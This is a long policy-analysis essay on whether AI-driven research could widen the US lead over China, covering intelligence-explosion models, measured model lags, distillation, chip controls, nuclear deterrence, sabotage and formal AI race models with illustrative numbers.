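Suppose an AI company uses its best model to write code, suggest ideas and run experiments, and the model finds a more efficient way to train AI. The company uses it to build a successor that is better at research, or efficient enough for the same chips to run twice as many copies. The successor then finds the next improvement sooner. A rival with a weaker model gets less help from it and falls further behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this process has arguably begun, because AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering.

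Progress in AI software could slow down even if AI does the research, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), progress speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, because each doubling of efficiency then provides enough extra AI researchers to make the next doubling come sooner. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows after an initial jump. The paper cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with either result.

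They apply the test to three feedback loops. The table's last column gives the room for improvement in effective compute, which counts the amount of computing power and how efficiently the software uses it.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Finds better training methods and data | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
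| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to produce them in bulk | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Runs robots that build more chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000 times |

These are very rough judgements from March 2025, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The loop that looks most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start.

The loops also favour different countries. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and most of the leading developers. If progress also requires better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence over it. If it requires many more factories, China and the Gulf states may do well because they can expand their industry quickly. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls,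 and slower growth in chips and factories follows. An American lead might then peak early and shrink as industrial capacity became more important.

### How explosive could it be?

Many models of this process assume the rate of improvement is proportional to *X*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *X* is the capability of AI. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and *X* reaches infinity on a particular date.

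Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models do not capture the importance of generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In an example he discusses from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if a generation can never take less than, say, a month, at most 48 generations fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each one adds.

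Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off near some limit. He points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year. He also warns that AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that the growth assumptions behind it have too little support. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, one of these is Nick Bostrom's assumption that AI becomes rapidly easier to improve as it becomes more capable. Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have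 brought diminishing returns in intelligence.

This is a good reply to Bostrom, but diminishing returns may not slow progress, because the number of AI researchers can grow faster than the problems get harder. In the standard economic model that Ord adapts, if doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up discovery by 52%, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain 41% harder to find, the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling. If gains became 62% harder to find, the growth rate would fall by 7% instead. Whether there is an explosion could therefore depend on a difference that nobody can currently measure. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists physical limits and shortages of computing power among other proposed bottlenecks. AI researchers who need to run large experiments may spend much of their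 time waiting for chips.

### Fast progress and a growing gap

A technology can improve quickly for everyone without anyone pulling ahead, or it can widen the capability gap between two states even though the follower falls no further behind in time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and treat a thousandfold increase as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, exactly seven months behind.

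| Pace of progress | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Advantage in GPT-sized jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent pace | 3.8 times | 0.2 |
| Twice as fast | 15 times | 0.4 |
| Five times as fast | 825 times | 1.0 |
| Ten times as fast | 680,000 times | 1.9 |

The lag is the same in every row, but the advantage it gives ranges from modest to almost two generations of AI. The advantage grows only while progress is accelerating, and stays the same size at any constant pace, even a very fast one.

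The advantage may also be brief. At ten times the recent pace, the leader's software would reach its limit, a trillionfold improvement, in a little over 14 months. A rival with enough chips would reach the same limit seven months later, closing the software gap.

Whether a gap is growing can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. For relative gains, the right scale is the one that best tracks what the leader could win or extract, and no AI benchmark measures that directly.

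### The measured lag since 2023

The research group Epoch AI combines test results into a Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, below OpenAI's o3 from that April (146.8) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (154.0).

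The American frontier sped up during this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. A seven-month lag therefore equals nearly twice as many points as before. Chinese developers have kept pace with a faster leader, which is evidence of strong catch-up, but they have not closed the gap.

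The size of the US lead over China in 2026 depends heavily on the test. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on an independent index, behind two American models, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

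Tests of hacking ability gave a very different result. A joint study by British and American government institutes, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

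Both results could be right. As models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap between them has to shrink. If one model gets 96% and another gets 90%, the second is about 6% behind but makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Hard tests leave more room for a lead to show. Skill at hacking is also a closer measure of usable power than an average score on general tests.

In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind at the end of July. In November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months. So the lag in months has risen and fallen since 2023 without a clear trend. These figures all compare released models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead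 than they suggest.

### Catching up by copying

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Access to these models limits how far behind a third country can fall, but it does less to help China catch up with the United States because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

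Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, probably matters more for China. McGuire describes companies querying an American model hundreds of thousands or millions of times to collect training data, which lets them skip a significant part of the enormously expensive process of developing a model. The White House and all three leading American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this on a massive scale. As evidence, McGuire notes that Kimi K3 tends to identify itself as Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

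Copying can hold a lag steady. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's own efforts would add 6 points a year and that copying closes the gap at a rate of 100% a year. With a gap of 8 points, copying adds 8 points a year, so China also advances by 14 and stays about seven months behind. The next table gives results for other numbers.

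| Case | American pace | China's own pace | Catch-up rate | Gap settles at | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 14 | 6 | 100% | 8 | 7 |
| AI doubles the American pace only | 28 | 6 | 100% | 22 | 9 |
| AI doubles both countries' own pace | 28 | 12 | 100% | 16 | 7 |
| Copying becomes half as effective | 14 | 6 | 50% | 16 | 14 |

In the starting case, a deal that raised the American lead from 8 points to 10 would widen it only temporarily. China would have more to copy, and half of the extra 2 points would be gone in about eight months. The extra lead would grow only if each additional point raised the American pace by more than a point a year. There is no sign of feedback that strong in the fairly steady lag since 2023, although humans did most of the research for much of that period.

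The lag also doesn't show how much of China's progress depends on copying. If China's own pace were 10 points a year and the catch-up rate were 50%, the gap would again settle at 8. But if the United States then slowed to 6 points a year, after 17 months it would still be 2 points ahead if China's own pace were 6, and level with China if that pace were 10. A rival that relies mostly on copying can follow closely but will struggle to overtake. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this distinction between homegrown and American-derived capability, and argue that what matters for a slowdown is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

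Spies could close a gap all at once by copying a model's weights or the methods behind it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expected the opposite once AI systems replace human researchers, because no human would then know the secrets or be able to pass them on. The argument seems right about human spies, but it assumes that the leader can secure its computers and trust its AI systems.

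### Chips and the limits of copying

A stolen or distilled model doesn't come with the chips to run it. In Ord's version of the economic model, the amount of AI research labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the United States had five times as much computing power for research, China could steal the best American model and still have only a fifth as many AI researchers. If, as assumed earlier, doubling the researchers speeds up discovery by 52%, American research would go about 2.6 times as fast as China's. The gap would start to open again the next day, so China would have to keep stealing models to keep up.

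This makes compute limits most important if AI does the research. For now, the limits seem to slow China down without stopping it. According to McGuire, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. He thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology as it tries to keep up. Since the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, he would deny Chinese companies the computing power for the parts of training that they can't copy. Scarce computing power also encourages developers to use it efficiently, and Bloomberg Intelligence described Chinese developers as taking a leaner approach. Ahmed listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could lengthen the lag.

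### From a better model to a stronger country

A country with a large lead in AI models must still put them to use before it gains a lead in national power. An army has to buy a system, connect it to its equipment and train people to use it. A manufacturer may have to rebuild its factory. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production.

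The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the broadest case for the importance of this stage in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies shift power through their spread across an economy, more than through who invents them or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because the United States spread machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them.

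On this view, a few months' lead in models is easy to lose. Suppose one country gets a model first but takes five years to put it to use, while its rival gets an equivalent model seven months later and takes three years. The rival has the model in use 17 months earlier.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe for a military version of the argument. If AI spreads gradually through economies, other states can develop and adopt it in time to keep rough military parity. They think a first developer would gain a decisive advantage only from an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap that also overcame nuclear deterrence.

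Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a lead could become decisive without a war. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can invest its output in more of them, which produce more output. Growth may then accelerate, with larger economies growing faster than smaller ones. Because countries trade, the relevant unit is a trading bloc. A bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States and its allies already have that much.

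Suppose such a bloc has 60% of world output and grows at 5% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The rest of the world is on the same path but ten years behind. The bloc's share reaches 67% after ten years and 86% after 18. Ord's doubts about explosive growth apply here too. The bloc's share levels off at about 73% if growth can't exceed 10% a year, and at 97% if growth can reach 35%. The argument therefore depends on economies doubling every couple of years, and most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much.

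To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading bloc would also have to prevent copying, and Forethought treats the risk of copying as the most convincing objection to this scenario. AI companies will want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, an American system might teach German workers to build better robots, which Germany would then have. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, at some cost to its own income.

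Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use, and AI might itself do some of the learning and reorganising. That would shorten the delay in office work and software. AI seems less likely to remove the delay in weapons production or mining, at least until robots do much of the building. For the next few years, Ding's account seems the better guide to most kinds of national power.

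### Which leads should make a state sensitive

The effect of a delay depends on what the gap does in the meantime. The next table returns to the 25/35 deal, with a stake of 100, a conversion rate of 0.01 and a cost of force of 10. It gives the *k* that an observer would infer from what A must eventually concede. A should refuse the deal when *k* is above 2.5. (B is certain to win once its lead reaches 50, so *k* can't go above 4.)

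| What happens to the gap each year | B can use it after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grows by 25% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Doubles | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Sensitivity is high only when the gap grows quickly and has time to do so. If the delay is long, a growing gap gets worse, but a shrinking one becomes harmless. If the delay is short, feedback and copying have little time to change the gap, so A has to judge it at its current size.

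The evidence on the lag between American and Chinese models fits the top two rows best. An extra lead probably fades or stays about the same, and most military and economic uses take years to develop. If an AI deal would give one state a modest lead, that usually shouldn't be a reason for the other to refuse it. Hacking is the main exception, because a model that can break into computers can be used without manufacturing anything first. The American advantage in hacking was large in July 2026, and a deal that widened it could be immediately dangerous.

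The bottom row would apply only if AI did most of the research, the follower couldn't match the leader's chips, and little was copied. A government can't rule this out, since Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating software progress at about 50%. But it would need to be fairly confident before turning down the 25/35 deal. If the gap would otherwise stay the same, A should refuse only if it thinks the gap has more than an 83% chance of doubling every year when B can use its lead after two years, or more than a 63% chance when B needs five.

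## Does AI make force cheaper to use?

In Powell's model, even a gap that doubles every year does A no harm if the cost of force, *c*, is high enough. The examples so far used a single value of *c*, but a state with advanced AI could use force in several ways, each with its own cost. It could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise strike, make threats or fight on a small scale, or secretly sabotage the rival's computers and factories. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, these costs are very different.

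### Conquering a nuclear-armed state

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI will make the losses and expense of conquest bearable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, but Fearon uses the term for anything from today's systems to machines far more capable than humans.

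He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A much weaker state can therefore be too dangerous to invade. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself.

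To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because both need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and the rival has many ways to respond. If he is correct, even an enormous economic lead doesn't let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

In the combined condition, nuclear weapons lower the conversion rate as well as raising the cost of force. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Extra factories help a state much more in the first kind of conflict than in the second.

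The weakest premise is the claim about what AI can't do, since nobody knows what a far more intelligent machine might invent. Fearon replies that some limits should hold for any machine. It can't break the laws of physics, and it can't predict the direction of an attack if a general chooses it by a private coin toss. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be real even if we find it hard to conceive of, citing a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair reason not to put the chance of such a threat at zero, but it doesn't help a government decide which deals to refuse, because almost any of them could lead to a weapon we can't imagine.

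Conquest may stay expensive even where nuclear weapons play no part. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that even if an AI finds the route through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, the attacker still has to take those losses. The winner then has to govern the territory, and the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite having more than enough military power.

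### What a disarming strike would take

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), however, worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, to show that people who want to race for superintelligence because it would be decisive should also expect rivals to attack before it is finished.

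On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy add a third method to Fearon's two, which is to cut the communications a rival needs to order a launch. But a blackout may be temporary, so Fearon thinks the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

A rough calculation shows how good the attacker would have to be. Suppose A has 200 nuclear weapons, and B loses 1,000 for each one that reaches a city. Each state holds half of a disputed territory worth 100, so B can win at most 50.

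| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Expected cost to B | Expected cost if missile defence stops 90% of survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 2 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 200 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 20 | 2 |

B could profit at 99.9% with a good missile defence, or at 99.99% without one. These figures assume that B knows its chances, but Fearon stresses that nobody can test such an attack in advance. If B thinks there is even a 1% chance of an unforeseen failure that would leave half of A's weapons intact, its expected loss rises by 1,000, or by 100 with the missile defence. B should then stay at peace in every row. Better AI might reduce this doubt, but B's leaders would have to trust the AI's assessment of the risk.

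In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues more concretely that AI could make disarming strikes feasible. He thinks they have been out of reach because they cost too much, not because they are physically impossible. For example, if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side buying interceptors goes broke first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

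His figures don't quite support his conclusion. A tenfold cut brings the interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. His example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the remaining cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 70% to 80%. That might happen, because parts such as star trackers, which help satellites orient themselves, cost far more than their materials. But it is a much bigger claim than saying AI could automate research and administration.

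A rival could also respond with countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, and decoys that play recordings of submarines. Fearon suggests that submarines could hide in large inland lakes, and that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the other country. Pimpale answers that a lagging state might not be able to afford enough countermeasures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly and cheaply each side can build. If Chinese AI trails American AI by about seven months, China would probably have similar AI engineers long before the United States finished launching its satellites. Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change this.

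The Cold War is a partial test. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The United States still didn't attack. Good tracking wasn't enough when a single submarine that escaped could have destroyed many cities.

### Threats and small wars

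Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can demand, but they limit it less on issues its rival cares less about. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. A threat that carries a 1% risk of such a war then has an expected loss of 100. If A values the disputed issue at 150 and B values it at 60, A will run that risk and B won't, regardless of which has the better AI. Winter-Levy gives Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the US has little leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough.

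If the issue is worth only 5 to each side, neither will risk nuclear war over it, and conventional strength matters again. Nuclear deterrence may even encourage fighting below the nuclear level, which scholars call the stability–instability paradox. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* finds an early version of the idea in B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely.

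AI could make limited wars easier to wage for whoever uses it first. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground while defenders watch and shoot at them. Hacking could also make commanders less sure that their own equipment will work, and so more reluctant to start complicated operations. Weisiger expects both sides to keep countering each other's innovations, as Russia and Ukraine have done with drones. Any such advantage from using AI first may therefore be brief, though a few months could be enough to seize an island.

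### Sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state that got too close to dominance could expect rivals to wreck its project, no state would gain by trying.

In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists what an attacker could target: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. Some of these attacks need few resources and put no soldiers in danger, so an attacker may try them even if they will probably fail. The attacker may also be able to hide its involvement, which makes it hard to deter because the victim has to know whom to punish. Even if the victim did know, a threat of nuclear retaliation for a few corrupted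 training runs wouldn't be very believable.

Small attacks also tend to do little damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of the malfunction idea, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which a government should decide the other side has gone too far. These are strong objections to relying on sabotage to stop a national AI programme, but weaker ones to occasional hacking to slow one down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, which would reduce the effect of each attack.

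If sabotage takes few resources, a state may have less reason to fear falling behind. A would normally refuse the 25/60 deal if it expected to concede 30 afterwards. But suppose A could sign and then spend 5 on sabotage that has a 50% chance of wiping out B's lead. Its expected concession falls to 15, so its expected gain is 25 − 5 − 15 = 5 and it should sign. If there is also a 10% chance that B finds out and does 100 worth of damage in return, A's expected loss from retaliation is 10, twice what it spends on the sabotage. A then expects to lose 5 overall and should refuse.

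The leader can use sabotage too, and AI may help it more than its rival. American models were far ahead in the 2026 hacking tests, so the United States might find it easier to damage Chinese data centres than China would to damage American ones. Fearon thinks that when both sides have AI, it could improve defence against hacking as much as attack. If so, sabotage by hacking might not get cheaper.

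### When belief is enough

Mueller distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Leaders decide whether to attack based on their beliefs, so a state that expects a disarming strike from its rival may start a war even if that strike would never work.

The same is true of refusing a deal. Suppose B's AI could never threaten A's nuclear weapons, but A's government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the deal would let it do so. If A expects to lose 500 if that happens and gain 25 if it doesn't, A will refuse, because a 10% chance of losing 500 outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 25. An observer who knew that B's AI posed no such threat would see no reason for A to care about the gap, and might conclude that A resents its rival's success.

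A state's beliefs about AI may be far from the facts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research that found Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power, although a company, Google DeepMind, built it. On the other hand, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI closely, partly through spying, so China's beliefs should be at least partly accurate. The paper also notes that many influential people in China doubt that the current kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might worry too little.

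The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI could become might make those leaders more likely to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leaves them less prepared for the technology's other dangers. They add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use force in a crisis.

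### When the state falling behind attacks

In the game that illustrated Powell's model, the state that gained more attacked. Fear of a future lead can reverse this. If B is building AI at home, A can't stop it by refusing a deal and may prefer to attack before B is ready. Katzke and Futerman argue that A would have to attack early, because it could no longer threaten B once B's AI had broken deterrence. They suggest that A might choose hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

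Suppose A would lose 500 if B gained a decisive lead and used it. Attacking is worthwhile for A if its losses from the attack would be less than 500 times the chance that B would otherwise gain and use that lead, times the chance that the attack prevents this. The next table uses invented values.

| A's attack | Cost to A | Chance that it works | A should attack if it puts the danger above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
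| Covert hacking | 5 | 20% | 5% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| All-out nuclear war | 500 or more | Any | Never |

The 100 in the middle row could be a one-in-five chance of a nuclear war in which A loses 500. If A were confident that it could keep the war limited, and so put that chance at one in twenty, the expected loss would be 25 and A should strike if the danger were above 10%. Wrongly believing that a small attack will stay small is therefore one of the more dangerous errors A could make.

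Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, would put the danger at 12.5%. In the table, that is enough to justify hacking, but not a missile strike with a one-in-five risk of nuclear war.

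Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study these pressures with a framework of four variables, which Import AI sets out:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is

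In the calculation above, the expected shift determines the size of the loss. The danger depends on both that shift and how inevitable conflict seems. The other two variables are in the middle columns of the table. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place work by Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of the debate, and work by Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

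Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the stronger state, but it would have the same motive as A in the example, because it would expect to lose ground as its rival caught up. It would also have some advantages over a state trying to prevent a monopoly, since it would know that AGI was possible and could use its own AI to plan the attack.

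The state that is behind has other reasons to hold back. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then put the technology to use more effectively. It would then want to copy American models, so it would have little reason to destroy the data centres that trained them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. Visible signs that AI was rapidly improving itself could make a government willing to take that risk again.

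### What a lead can win at these costs

The United States and China can't win much with the kinds of force that would bring them only small losses, and the kinds that could win a great deal would bring them very large losses. So a gap in AI gains should matter, but usually not enough to block a deal.

Suppose again that each unit of B's lead adds one percentage point to its chance of winning any dispute. After the 25/60 deal, B is 35 ahead. In a dispute over an island worth 40, where fighting costs B 10, A has to concede 14 − 10 = 4. If B can also use hacking to pressure A over trade terms worth 20, at a cost of 1, A concedes another 7 − 1 = 6. B can't fight for everything the two states own, worth 1,000, without risking its own cities. A therefore concedes 10 in total and keeps 15 of the 25 it gained. An observer would infer a *k* of about 10/35 = 0.29, well below the 0.71 at which A should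 refuse.

If B's AI could defeat A's nuclear deterrent, the cost of fighting for everything might fall to 10. A would then have to concede another 340. The deal is worth 15 to A if deterrence survives, so A should refuse if it thinks signing would raise the chance that deterrence fails by more than about 4.4 percentage points.

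## Models of an AI race: the value of winning and the cost of shared disaster

So far, A has had to decide whether a deal was dangerous because B would gain more from it. Most formal work on AI competition models a race instead. Two or more developers try to be the first to build a very powerful AI, each can go faster by taking less care, and carelessness could cause a disaster that hits everyone. The developers don't compare shares of a deal, but the modeller still has to choose a number for how bad it is for one side if another wins, and that number is effectively a relative-gains term.

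### Enmity

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013). Each of *n* teams has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The variable *e* is called enmity. When it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

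Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *µ*. If all *n* teams choose safety level *s*, the winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* if the AI is safe, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a chance of 1/*n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety (*s* = 1) if that value is above 1.

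With *µ* at 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

A higher *µ* means that capability matters more and corner-cutting matters less. If *µ* is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full care, but only if neither knows its own capability or the other's. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns the other's, because two teams that know they are nearly equal in capability both have a strong reason to cut corners.

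Enmity combines two motives that Grieco and Powell kept apart. Suppose a safe AI is worth 100 to the state that builds it and 40 to its rival, which gains from benefits such as cheaper medicines, while a disaster leaves both with nothing. A state that cares only about its own payoff has an enmity of 0.6, because losing is worth 40% as much as winning. If it expects the winner to extort the 40 from it later, its enmity is 1, for the kind of reason Powell gave. Its enmity is also 1 if it expects to keep the 40 but has a relative-gains weight, *r*, of 0.4, because losing is then worth 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0.

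If *r* is above 0.4 in this example, the state would prefer the disaster to its rival winning. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out of the model.

### Why more contestants raise the danger

Snidal found that concern for relative gains does less damage when there are more states, but in the table above, extra teams make a disaster more likely. The results differ because the extra states in Snidal's model gain nothing when A and B sign a deal, so A pulls ahead of each one. In a race, each extra state is instead a competitor that might win, and A loses if any of them does.

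An extra team also gives A less reason to be careful. A's carelessness can cause a disaster only if A wins, and with five equal teams that happens a fifth of the time. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, A gets the same advantage from a small cut in safety however many teams there are.

Snidal's dilution still occurs in the race. Suppose that each loser gets half as much as the winner, that a disaster leaves everyone with 0, and that *r* is 0.5. With two states, the loser is behind its only competitor, and its enmity is 1. With five, the loser is behind one state but level with three others, so its enmity is only 0.75. With *µ* at 1, this lowers the chance of disaster in the five-state race to 73%, from the 80% it would be if enmity were still 1. The chance with two states is 50%, so adding states still makes disaster more likely despite the dilution.

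Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

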